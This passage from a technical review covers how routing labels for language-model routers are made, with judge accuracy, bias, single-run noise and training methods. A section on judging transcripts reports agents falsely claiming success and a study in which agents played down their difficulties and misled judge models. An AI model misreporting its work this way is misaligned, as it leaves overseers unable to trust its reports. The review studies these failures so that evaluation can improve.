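Opus chose the top tier for 7 of the 147 top-tier steps and assigned 63 to the tier below, 43 to the mid tier and 34 to the lowest. It also chose the top tier for two steps that didn't need it. Its precision on top-tier steps was 78%, based on only nine choices, and its recall was 5%. Opus agreed with the labels 53% of the time on whether a step needed the top tier, with a kappa of 0.04. A router that never chose the top tier would have agreed 51% of the time.

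Opus did no better at choosing the exact tier, matching 27% of the labels. Always choosing the lowest tier would have matched 28%, and always choosing the top tier would have matched 49%. Opus was weakest in the middle third of each run, where agents do most of their editing and testing. There it chose too low a tier for 73% of steps, compared with 46% in the first third and 53% in the last.

All 40 code-repair runs failed under Opus's choices, but this result adds little because nobody executed those choices. Yang and colleagues count a run as failed if any step gets a lower tier than its label, and the runs average 8.4 steps. A router that chose too low a tier on one step in ten, at random, would fail about 59% of runs of that length. A rule-based router that used only metadata identified 105 of the 168 top-tier steps in the full set, far more than Opus did, and still failed 39 of the 40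 runs.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how well Opus would label whole transcripts, because it tested Opus as a router. Opus saw only the prefix, and the single prompt allowed one token for the answer, with no room for reasoning. The prompt may also have biased Opus towards cheap models, because it gave success rates for whole tasks. A cheap model that can repair many bugs unaided seems a sensible choice for a single step.

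A fairly cheap way to test labelling itself would be to give a current model the complete transcripts from the TwinRouterBench runs, let it reason, and compare the tiers it chooses with the existing labels. Without such a test, a developer who asks a frontier model for the cheapest sufficient tier has little idea how often the answer is right.

### Why transcripts are hard to judge

Length is the most obvious difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy at finding the faulty step fell to nearly zero in runs of 93 to 130 steps. The code-repair transcripts that Deshpande and colleagues used averaged more than 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of their eight models. Screenshots add to the problem. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) required a judge to assess every step of a run from a single request containing up to 500 megabytes of images, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled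 it.

One remedy is to let the judge search the transcript with tools instead of reading it all at once. On the hard AgentHorizon examples, this raises balanced accuracy for some models and lowers it for others.

| Judge | Searching with tools | Reading everything at once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.2% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 70.4% | 77.6% |
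| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 64.6% | 69.5% |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's score by 12 points and lowered the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's by 7. The right-hand column isn't a clean comparison between models, because the Gemini and Qwen judges received screenshots merged four to an image and the GPT judges did not. Developers would benefit from trying both methods with the model that will write the labels.

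A plausible but wrong result is hard to spot in a transcript of any length, because most of the transcript looks fine. In one recording, the person completed the task but also published changelog text that the instruction hadn't asked for, and Opus 4.7 accepted it. Agents make similar mistakes. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes GPT-5.5's typical failure as finalising plausible work before checking exact identifiers and hard constraints. To catch such errors, a judge has to check those details against the instruction.

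Agents also report successes that didn't happen, and judges sometimes accept these reports. In one AgentRewardBench run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested this tendency by comparing two browser agents that succeeded about equally often. The first described its difficulties plainly, while the second played them down. Two judge models overestimated the second agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

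In a more controlled test, the researchers changed only the agent's stated reasoning and left its actions and screenshots alone. This turned many correct failure verdicts into successes. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The models tested were mostly from 2025, and current ones may be harder to mislead. If the weakness persists, the router's training labels would overrate whichever model in the pool describes its work most confidently. This problem is separate from judges' preferences for long answers and for their own model's work.

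Transcripts often leave out what the agent changed, so a judge that sees only the transcript has to rely more on the agent's own account. Failed runs often finish without an error message, as *MAESTRO* notes, so the log alone can look like a success. Some developers therefore give the judge more than the log. The judges in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) receive a list of the agent's database changes. The judge in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gets the test code, the test output and a reference solution along with the transcript. *AJ-Bench* (2026) lets the judge inspect the environment with tools, and reports that such judges beat those that only read.

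Extra evidence doesn't always help, though. AgentRewardBench tested GPT-4o mini as a judge and varied how much of the final web page it was given. With neither a screenshot nor a text version of the page, precision was 60.7% and recall 73.9%. The text version raised recall to 86.1% but barely changed precision. The screenshot alone gave the best precision, 64.5%, compared with 62.1% when both were supplied. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and a current one might do better with both.

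Reference answers have a larger effect. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro agreed with human annotators on 92.2% of 720 samples when it had a reference answer and 80.8% when it didn't. Reference answers help less reliably with finding the faulty step. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read short runs one step at a time, it found the faulty step in 26% of them with the correct final answer and 15% without it. On longer runs, it scored 7% with the answer and 9% without. A judge that has the right answer can tell that the run went wrong, but in a long log it still has dozens of steps to choose from.

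Old logs seldom include a reference answer, but a developer can save test output and the final state of files and databases as each run finishes. Saving them then takes little effort, and they are often impossible to recover later.

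## How judge bias and single runs distort routing labels

A judge that is usually right can still produce misleading routing labels if its mistakes favour some models over others. Routing labels compare models, so a judge that underrates all of them equally distorts the labels less than one that underrates the best models most. Even with a perfect judge, labels can be misleading because developers usually run each model once per task, and a single run can succeed or fail by luck.

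### A judge checked against answer keys

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) measured the first problem. Garg and Sagtani ran four models from Google's Gemma 4 family, with about 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion parameters, on 51,689 queries, which gave 206,756 query-model pairs. The queries came from six datasets of exam questions, coding problems and everyday requests. A judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points, with 2 meaning correct and complete. Each query's routing label was the smallest model that scored 2.

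Two of the datasets, MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects) and MedQA (medicine), are multiple-choice, so Garg and Sagtani could also compare the chosen letters with an answer key. The table shows the share of responses that each method counted as correct.

| Model | MMLU, judge | MMLU, answer key | MedQA, judge | MedQA, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 4B | 47.3% | 62.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
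| 26B | 54.5% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 78.4% |
| 31B | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

On MMLU the judge underrated every model, and it underrated better models by more. It scored the 31B model 23.8 points below its answer-key score and the 2B model about 11 points below. As a result, moving from the smallest model to the largest appeared to gain 15.9 points, when the gain by the answer key was 28.9. Under the decision rule, a developer who trusted the judge would pay at most a little over half of what the 31B model was worth on these questions.

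On MedQA the judge erred the other way, overrating the two larger models and underrating the two smaller ones, so the gain from the largest model looked like 50.7 points instead of 40.4. Garg and Sagtani think the judge was partly grading style. The larger models wrote confident, well-organised medical prose, and the judge often gave them full marks even when they chose the wrong answer.

The answer-key figures are also flawed because they exclude responses in which the checker found no answer letter. On MMLU, these were 12.4% of the 2B model's responses and 5.4% of the 31B model's. Counting them all as wrong would lower the two models' accuracy to about 46.6% and 77.7%. The larger model would then lead by about 31 points, so the main result holds, but the judge would have underrated the 2B model by only about four points.

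The judge was the 26B Gemma with reasoning switched on, which has the same weights as one of the four candidates and is not a frontier model. Current frontier models are probably much better judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 350 pairs of responses in which one was objectively better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each picked the better response 96% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81% of the time, all with reasoning switched off where the model had it. The Gemma study is therefore better evidence of how a judge can distort routing labels than of how much a frontier labeller would distort them.

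### Truncated and unreadable answers

Much of the judge's harshness on MMLU may have come from responses that were cut short. Garg and Sagtani limited MMLU responses to 256 tokens, and 65% of them hit the limit. For MedQA, the limit was 512 tokens, and 57% of responses hit it.

Truncation and judge bias overlap on MMLU, though Garg and Sagtani treat them as separate problems. Since the checker found a letter in at least 87.6% of each model's responses, more than half of all MMLU responses must have been cut off but still contained a readable answer. Such a response gets full credit under the answer key if the letter is right, but a judge told to give 2 points only to complete responses can reasonably score it lower.

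The same judge gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model from another family, 81.0% on a smaller sample of the questions, close to what the 31B Gemma scored by the answer key. So something about Gemma's responses lowered their scores, rather than the judge being harsh on MMLU answers in general. The length of the responses is an obvious possible cause, though Garg and Sagtani don't report the judge's accuracy on complete responses separately.

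A label based on a truncated response partly reflects the token limit. If the deployed models can write longer answers, the label may be wrong for them even if the judge assessed the truncated text correctly. Garg and Sagtani recommend limits that cut off fewer than 5% of responses.

Smaller models more often give answers that the checker can't read. On MedQA, the checker found no answer letter in 5.2% of the 2B model's responses, compared with 0.6% of the 31B model's. A developer who counts these responses as failures will send some queries to a larger model only because it follows formatting instructions better. That can be the right choice if the product needs the format, but otherwise a more forgiving checker would be cheaper.

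Judge errors also affect how many queries seem too hard for every model. By the judge's scores, 17% of the queries were solved by no Gemma model. When Garg and Sagtani gave 1,155 of these to DeepSeek V3, it solved 46.7% of the MMLU queries and 36.2% of the MedQA queries, which means that many were too hard only for the Gemma models.

They also argue that the judge missed failures on MedQA, where it rated 3.0% of queries unsolvable while the answer key implies about 16.7%. But 16.7% is the share that the 31B model got wrong. A smaller model will have answered some of those queries correctly, so the true unsolvable share is lower, and the comparison doesn't show how far off the judge was.

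### Majority collapse

In majority collapse, a trained router chooses the most common label for almost every input. Garg and Sagtani saw this when they trained three routers on 12,000 queries from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. The label was the 2B model for 79.3% of these queries, the 4B model for 10.0%, the 26B model for 6.5% and the 31B model for 4.2%. The imbalance was milder across all six datasets, where the 2B model was the cheapest successful model for about 61% of the queries that at least one model solved.

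The 79.3% may include queries that no model solved. The judge gave the 2B model full marks on 66.4% of Alpaca queries and found 13.4% unsolvable, which adds up to 79.8%. Sending an unsolvable query to the cheapest model makes sense, but if the judge wrongly rejects a correct answer that only the 31B model gave, the query also looks unsolvable and the router learns to send it to the 2B model.

The three routers were a logistic regression on simple features such as query length and punctuation, a small neural network on the same features, and DistilBERT, a small language model that took the query text as input. On 3,000 test queries, they chose the labelled model 79.27%, 79.30% and 79.40% of the time, nearly the same as the 79.3% from always choosing the 2B model. The first two routers found none of the queries that needed a larger model, and DistilBERT found only 3.6% of those labelled 26B.

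The arithmetic shows why this happens. A router that picks the most probable label will choose the 31B model over the 2B model only if

P(31B | x) > P(2B | x)

By Bayes' rule, this requires the features x to be at least about 19 times (79.3 / 4.2) as common among queries labelled 31B as among those labelled 2B. Query length and punctuation will almost never be that informative. A router that weighs chances of success against costs does not have to meet this threshold.

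In one control, Garg and Sagtani replaced the features with random numbers. In another, they shuffled the labels to break any link with the queries. Accuracy was 79.30% both times, so an accuracy of 79% was not evidence that a router had learned anything.

The controls don't establish Garg and Sagtani's conclusion that the imbalance in the labels alone caused the collapse. The controls show that a router with useless inputs collapses, but the real features may have been nearly useless too. In a further test, Garg and Sagtani weighted the examples so that each label counted equally in training. Accuracy fell to 41.6%, but the router correctly identified 47.1% of the queries labeled 2B, 13.3% of those labeled 4B, 9.3% of those labeled 26B and 54.8% of those labeled 31B. The average is 31%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The features contained some useful information, but not much, so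 weak inputs probably contributed to the collapse as well.

Nearly all of a collapsed router's mistakes send a query to a model that is too small. This was true of 621 of the 622 errors on the test queries. In one MedQA case, the question was which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The router chose the 2B model, which answered "rickets", the disease the supplement prevents. Both larger models answered correctly.

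Garg and Sagtani estimate that poor labels and collapse lose 13 to 17 points on knowledge questions. The 13 points are the difference between the two estimates of the gain on MMLU, 15.9 and 28.9 points. They did not test whether a router retrained on better labels would recover any of this loss. Their routers were not trained on MMLU or MedQA, so the biases they measured there can't have caused the collapse on Alpaca.

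### Length and position

The main biases described in the older literature on judges are preferences for longer responses and for whichever response comes first (or second). Both biases are weaker in the best current models, though not in all of them.

Norman and colleagues measured position bias by showing each pair of responses in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first response half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 deviated from that by 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and the small Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. If a developer always shows the cheap model's response first, a judge that favors the first position will skew the routing labels toward the cheap model.

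The usual precaution is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the responses, and treat a changed verdict as a tie. But according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping lowered the accuracy of three judges by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading responses.

Repeating a question with the answers in the same order does not help with position bias. Of the 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias and also the most repeatable verdicts, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. A judge can make the same error every time, so a developer who checks only for consistency will mistake a biased judge for an accurate one.

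The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a response's extra length and the verdict, at most 0.01 for any judge. *Judging the Judges* tested length more directly by padding responses with extra text. Gemini and Llama judges preferred the padded versions, Claude leaned towards the shorter ones, and GPT-4o had almost no preference. All of them preferred a longer response when the shorter one was incomplete. Judges that read images may be more biased by length. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), padding swayed such judges more than order did, which is a concern for anyone labelling web-agent runs from screenshots.

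A judge's length bias can distort routing labels because models differ in how much they write. On the coding problems in Garg and Sagtani's study, the 2B model wrote 50% to 65% more than the 31B model. A judge biased toward long responses would overrate the 2B model on these problems, and a router trained on its labels would learn to use that model too often.

### When the labeller is also in the pool

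Judges also tend to favour their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this on coding problems where unit tests had already determined whether the code was correct. Twelve models wrote code, and each then judged whether every model's code would pass each test. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge wrongly marked failed tests as passed, then divided the rate for the judge's own code by the average rate for code from unrelated model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

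The ratio was 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge overall, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its ratio compares small error rates.

A strong model's mistakes may be harder for any judge to spot, which could make a judge look biased when it isn't. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how hard it was for all twelve judges to assess. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, but it was zero in the easiest group. The bias also depends on the task. On simple written instructions, such as avoiding commas, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, with an uncertainty range wide enough to include no bias.

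Hiding model names from a judge does little to reduce its bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges ranked them, and removing the names eliminated only about 8% of the bias. Judges seem to prefer the kind of answer they would write themselves. That would also explain the earlier research cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), in which judges favoured models that behave similarly to them. A labeller may therefore also overrate cheaper models from the same company or models trained on its output.

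Self-preference is especially harmful in routing labels because the router has to choose between models, and the bias favors one of them. It raises that model's estimated success rate on every kind of task where the bias appears, whereas a general weakness in the judge, such as missing subtle bugs, affects every candidate to some degree.

If a labeller favours its own responses, the effect on the router depends on the labeller's tier in the model pool. A frontier labeller is usually in the top tier. If it passes its own failed attempts, tasks that no model can do get a top-tier label, and the router sends them to the most expensive models, which fail. If the labeller compares responses side by side, it may also reject responses from cheaper models that were good enough. With a mid-tier labeller, the greater danger is that the router won't send hard tasks to the stronger model that could have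 done them.

Even a small bias can change the result when scores are close. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against written criteria, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Llama judges showed no such preference there.

Garg and Sagtani's judge was also one of the models it graded, but their figures don't suggest that it favoured its own answers over those of its sibling, the 31B model. It underrated its own MMLU answers by about 22.5 points and the 31B model's by 23.8, and it overrated both models' MedQA answers by between five and six points. They still recommend using a judge from a different model family.

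If that isn't possible, changing how the judge is asked can reduce the bias somewhat. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in side-by-side comparisons than when judges checked one response against a list of criteria. A vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias further but didn't remove it.

### What a single run can show

Suppose two models each succeed on a task 70% of the time. If a developer runs each once, there is a 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% chance that one succeeds and the other fails. The developer would then label one model as better although the two are equally good. Adding more models to the pool creates more chances for one to win by luck. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

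*From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often luck changes routing labels. The study used 200 training queries from each of three datasets: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and DROP (reading passages that require counting and arithmetic). GPT-4o rewrote each query five times without changing its meaning. Six models then answered every version five times, giving 25 responses per query from each model, or 30,000 per dataset.

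Each response's score was its quality minus a small penalty for its cost. A single-run label is based on one response per model, so the 25 sets of responses gave 25 such labels for each query. The preferred model changed at least once across these labels for 97.0% of GPQA queries, 66.5% of DROP queries and 64.5% of MATH-500 queries.

These rates exaggerate how unreliable a typical label is, because one deviation among 25 runs counts as a change. If each single-run label had only a 10% chance of deviating, and the runs were independent, 93% of queries would show a change. On DROP, a single-run label differed from the label based on the average of all 25 runs 47.1% of the time, which is a more useful measure.

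Some differences in routing labels are harmless. When several models answer correctly, the label goes to the one with the cheapest response, and that cost depends on how many tokens the model happened to write. The label can therefore switch between two cheap models with little effect on the user.

On GPQA and MATH-500, the instability came mostly from chance differences between responses to the same wording, while on DROP, rewording the question mattered slightly more. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, did not eliminate the instability. In a separate test, the preferred model changed for 88% of queries at a temperature of 0.7 and for the same share at 0.3.

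### Training on repeated runs

Lai and colleagues propose a method called DARS, for distribution-aware routing supervision. It scores each model m on each query x by

U(x, m) = μ_q(x, m) − λμ_c(x, m) − βσ_q(x, m)

Here μ_q is the average quality over the repeated runs, μ_c is the average cost as a share of the highest cost in the dataset, and σ_q is the standard deviation of the quality. λ is 0.05 and β is 0.2. The model with the highest U becomes the label, or the router learns to predict the quantities in the formula directly.

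Suppose one model is right in 20 of 25 runs and another in 24. Their average qualities are 0.80 and 0.96, and their standard deviations are 0.40 and about 0.20. Before cost, the first scores 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72 and the second 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. The standard deviation penalty widens the gap between them from 0.16 to 0.20, so the more reliable model can cost more and still score higher. When answers are either right or wrong, the success rate determines the standard deviation, so the penalty adds no new information about the model and only changes how much reliability counts.

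The team trained seven kinds of router on DARS labels and on single-run labels. They tested each on three datasets, once with reworded queries and once with repeated responses to the original wording. The DARS-trained routers scored higher in 40 of the 42 comparisons. The average improvement was about 0.018 on a scale where a free, perfect answer scores 1. The largest gain was 0.062, for the MIRT router on reworded MATH-500 queries, and the largest loss was 0.016.

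This is a small gain given how often the labels changed, probably because random errors partly cancel in training. It is also close in size to the chance variation between sets of single-run labels. On GPQA, the results for several of the routers had a standard deviation of about 0.02 across 100 such sets, so a developer with a lucky set could do about as well as with DARS.

More than half of the benefit seems to come from the penalty for variability. For MIRT, the average score was 0.612 with single-run labels, 0.626 with repeated runs but no penalty, and 0.648 with the full formula. This is surprising because the tests did not reward consistency itself, and it suggests that cleaner labels explain only part of the benefit.

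The full method needs 25 times as many model calls as single-run labelling. Using three rewrites with three responses each needs nine times as many and did nearly as well. On GPQA, Lai and colleagues tried starting with four runs and adding more only if the results varied a lot or the top two models were close. This brought the average down to 7.75 runs but cut generated tokens by less than 0.1%, so it would save very little money.

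The DARS experiments did not include a comparison with spending the same budget on more queries. The calls needed to run 200 queries 25 times could label 5,000 queries once. With only 200 training queries, a router can average out little of the noise, so DARS may look better here than it would on a large dataset.

### How much of the difference between models is luck

On larger datasets, noise seems to explain less of the gap between real routers and a perfect one. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best routers scored almost the same as one another, but 10 to 30 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model whose recorded answer was right. The perfect router may score higher partly because it benefits from lucky runs. To test this, Lu and colleagues ran each model ten times on one benchmark and counted it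 as correct on a question if most of its answers were. The perfect router's score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap remained.

This is consistent with the DARS results, because the share of queries that at least one model can answer may barely change even when the preferred model changes on many of them. But it does mean repeated runs would not close most of the gap. Lu and colleagues think routers mainly learn which models are better on average, and have trouble telling from a query alone when a generally weaker model will do better.

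*What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) separates real differences between models from luck more precisely. If model m has a success rate p_m on a query, a router that chooses one model in advance can achieve a success rate of at most max(p_m). If each model runs once, independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − ∏(1 − p_m). With ten models that each succeed 10% of the time, the router's limit is 10%, but the chance of at least one success is 65%. A developer who looks only at the recorded successes would think that good routing could solve most of these queries.

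Real pools are less extreme. Chen used 30 responses from each of 11 small open models and estimated the difference between the two figures at 3.5 points on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA-Diamond. Most questions showed no difference, typically because one model was right every time. The difference was concentrated in 113 of the 500 mathematics problems and 73 of the 198 science questions, where it averaged 14 to 16 points. Repeated runs help most on queries like these, where no model is reliable but several sometimes succeed.

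Single-run labels are less noisy when the task is easy for the model. A follow-up paper, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), again ran each model 30 times on MATH-500. Llama 3.3 70B, which was right 76% of the time, gave both right and wrong answers on 195 of the 500 problems. Two NVIDIA reasoning models, both right 96% of the time, did so on only 65 and 63. Their results would probably vary more on harder problems.

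With the reasoning models, a router also had little room to improve the score. Picking the best of the three models for each problem would have scored at most about 1.3 points higher than always using the smaller reasoning model. Yet for one pair of models, the apparent score of a perfect router ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending only on which of the 30 runs Chen used. Running the smaller reasoning model three times solved about as many problems as running all three models once each, so much of the apparent gain from combining models came from the extra attempts.

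A simple way to check for this is to choose the best model on one run and score that choice on another. *VidRouteBench* (2026) did this for video-generation models and settings, and 47% of the apparent advantage of choosing per prompt remained. The share that remains depends on how much the candidates differ. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026), chance alone reproduced much of the apparent advantage of combining lightly trained variants of a model. Variants trained more heavily on different datasets had real specialities, and routers benefited from them in some settings.

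### Single runs of agents

DARS has not been tried on agents. A single agent run is likely to be even less reliable, because one early choice can change everything after it. On one expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Comparing one run of each could make either model look far better than the other.

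Benchmark averages hide the distortion in individual routing labels. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports that two agents' success rates varied by only about one point between full repeats of the test, and that rejudging the same runs changed them by a similar amount. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), single-run success rates varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

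Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the benchmark score, which averages them. For a benchmark of 500 independent tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the score implies that p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of passing a given task, averages 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. The chance that two runs of the same task give different results is 2p(1 − p), which averages about 22%. A developer who reran the model could therefore get a different label on more than one task in five, even if the benchmark score moved by only a point or two.

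Repeating agent runs is expensive. TwinRouterBench's search for step labels can take 180 runs for one 20-step task, and running each one nine times would bring the total to 1,620. Few developers will pay for that on every task. Repeats are most useful where the result could change the label, such as a step where a cheap model succeeded on its only attempt. If the model then fails two more runs, the developer can avoid training the router to rely on it at that step.

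## Which situations the labelled transcripts cover

Correct labels help a router only in situations like those in the labelled transcripts. The router still picks a model when an input is unfamiliar, but its choice then depends on which labelled examples happen to look similar. Some gaps in coverage come from how developers select transcripts, and others appear only after the router is deployed.

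### Tasks that no model solved

TwinRouterBench contains only tasks that a strong model solved. Yang and colleagues dropped failed runs so that a task's difficulty would not be mistaken for a routing error. This is reasonable, because the search for the cheapest sufficient tier has to start from a successful run. But in their live test, Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved only 74 of 100 coding tasks, so the same filter would have removed up to 26 of the tasks that the router had to handle.

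A router trained on the remaining tasks learns to send hard-looking steps to the top tier. On a task that no model can do, it will probably choose the most expensive model, although the cheapest would waste less money. To avoid this, the router needs examples of tasks that every model in the pool failed, with a low chance of success recorded for each model instead of a tier.

Keeping only successful transcripts also makes the strong model look more reliable than it is. Suppose it solves half of a company's tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. If the developer runs each task once and keeps the successes, 75% of the remaining tasks come from the easier half. The strong model succeeds in every transcript kept from the harder half, although it would fail those tasks 70% of the time.

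Benchmarks often filter out whole datasets too. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a pool of 20 small models without the datasets on which they all did poorly, and a pool of 13 flagship models without the datasets that had become too easy. This makes routers easier to compare, but it also means that the choice of model probably matters more often in the benchmark than in ordinary traffic.

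### Logs of earlier routing decisions

A company that already routes its traffic has logged results only from the model its old router selected for each task. Suppose a cheap model solves 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, while a strong model solves 95% and 70%. If 90% of the cheap model's tasks were easy and 90% of the strong model's were hard, the log would show a success rate of 83% for the cheap model and 72.5% for the strong one. A router trained on those averages would favor the cheap model, although the strong one is better at both kinds of task.

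Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, train routers on such logs with a method from causal inference, the doubly robust estimator. It estimates how useful model m would have been on query x as

r(x, m) + 1[m was used] × (y − r(x, m)) / p(m | x)

Here r is a prediction learned from the log, y is the logged result, and p is the estimated chance that the old router would choose m for such a query. The term 1[m was used] equals 1 for the model that ran and 0 for the others, so their predictions stay unchanged.

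Suppose a model always succeeds on a certain kind of query, but its predicted success rate r is 0.6, and the old router chose it with probability p = 0.25. When the router chose the model, the estimate is 0.6 + 0.4 / 0.25 = 2.2, which is above the maximum possible success rate of 1. For the other three-quarters of these queries, the estimate stays at 0.6. The average is (2.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 1, which is the model's true success rate even though the prediction was wrong. The method is called doubly robust because its estimates are right on average if either r or p is accurate.

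The method requires a log of everything that influenced both the original choice of model and the result. If staff switched to the strong model whenever a customer phoned to complain, and nobody logged the calls, the correction will be wrong. Every model must also have had some chance of receiving every kind of query. If the old router never sent contracts to the cheap model, no formula can recover how that model would have handled them. If it sent 1% of contracts there, each of those results is weighted a hundredfold and the estimates become very noisy. Tsiourvas and colleagues limit such extreme weights. Methods that correct judge labels with a small trusted set need a similar overlap between the trusted set and the judge-labelled data.

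They tested their approach on SPROUT, a dataset with results from 13 models on about 44,000 prompts. For each prompt, they hid all but one model's result. The table shows average utility, which is accuracy minus λ times cost.

| Training method | λ = 0 | λ = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged results, no correction for selection | 66.9 | 54.1 |
| A separate prediction of utility for each model | 83.3 | 63.2 |
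| Doubly robust estimates, learned by regression | 83.5 | 63.6 |
| Doubly robust estimates, trained directly on the routing decision | 85.0 | 65.5 |
| Results from all 13 models | 86.0 | 67.0 |

The best method comes within 1.5 points of a router with access to every model's result. Most of the improvement comes from predicting each model's utility separately. The doubly robust estimates add only 0.2 to 0.4 points to that, less than training directly on the routing decision adds.

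The simulated logs were probably too easy a test to show how much the correction helps. For each prompt, Tsiourvas and colleagues picked the logged model at random, making a model that had answered correctly about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that had not. Every model therefore had at least a 3% chance of being picked on every prompt. A real router may send all coding work to one model and all translation to another, and its log would then have no data for comparing the two models on the same kind of task.

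A company can create the overlap by routing a little of its traffic at random. If 2% of requests go to a randomly chosen model from a pool of four, each model gets at least 0.5% of every kind of request, or 500 results from 100,000 requests. The company also knows the exact probabilities, so it does not have to estimate p. Some answers will be worse, so it makes sense to do this where mistakes do little harm.

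### Histories that change once the router acts

If a strong model produced the original transcripts, every labelled prefix contains that model's work. Once a router gives a step to a cheap model, later prefixes also contain the cheap model's output, perhaps with a failed tool call or a wrong conclusion. The router must then choose a model for the next step based on an input unlike its training examples, and a bad choice makes the following prefix differ from them even more.

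Suppose a router chooses wrongly on 2% of familiar steps and, in the worst case, gets every step after its first mistake wrong because those steps are all unfamiliar. Over 20 steps it makes about 3.7 wrong choices on average, compared with 0.4 if mistakes had no effect on later steps. In this case, for small error rates, the expected number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

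The usual remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method from imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy an expert's decisions. The developer trains a first router on the original labels, lets it run, and collects the prefixes it reaches. The expert labels those prefixes, the developer adds them to the old examples and retrains the router, and the cycle repeats. With a frontier model as the expert, each round requires only running the router and having the frontier model read another batch of transcripts. Execution-verified labels require many more runs, because the developer has to run the alternatives from each new prefix.

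TwinRouterBench covers some of the situations that follow a cheaper model's step, since its later prefixes contain real output from the cheaper tiers already chosen for earlier steps. But all of that output comes from runs that went on to pass, so the labels cover few, if any, prefixes in which a cheap model has just done lasting damage, which is when switching to a stronger model matters most.

Despite this gap, a simple router, a logistic regression trained on the labels, solved 75 of the 100 live coding tasks for $25.66, while Opus alone solved 74 for $54.73. The router's inputs were the latest user request and simple facts such as the number of messages. A weaker model's output changes these less than it changes the full text of the history. The live tasks were also close to the training data, since they all came from two Python projects, Astropy and Django, as did at least 19 of the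 40 labelled code repairs. The result is encouraging for those two projects, but other codebases may be harder.

### Situations too rare to appear

If a situation makes up 0.1% of traffic, the chance that 1,000 randomly chosen steps include no example of it is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A developer needs about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of at least one example, and one example is rarely enough to learn from.

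Steps from the same run resemble one another, so they tend to cover fewer situations than the same number of steps from different runs. TwinRouterBench's 336 labelled code-repair steps come from only 40 tasks. A kind of bug that affects 2% of tasks has a 45% chance of being absent from a random sample of 40, however many steps each task has.

**Stratified sampling** guarantees examples of situations that the developer can recognise in advance. The developer sorts past transcripts into groups, for example by tool or by stage of the run, and labels a set number from each. If a group makes up 0.1% of traffic, giving it 50 of 1,000 labels yields 50 examples instead of the one expected from random sampling. To estimate overall accuracy or cost from this sample, each of those 50 examples should have a weight of 0.02, so that together they count as one example.

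In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test set for routers on this principle. They used the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to classify books, to spread 8,400 queries over 44 categories. They also balanced the kinds of thinking the queries require, from simple recall to judgement, and removed near-duplicates.

The safest approach is to form groups from what the router can see in the prefix. If a developer picks extra failed runs instead, failure will look more common after a given prefix than it is. The router will then overestimate the risk and spend too much, unless the extra runs carry less weight in training.

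**Uncertainty sampling** uses a first version of the router to choose which prefixes to label. The developer labels those where the router's top two models score almost the same, because a label is most likely to change the decision there. This method can miss situations absent from the router's training data, because the router may still score one model well above the rest.

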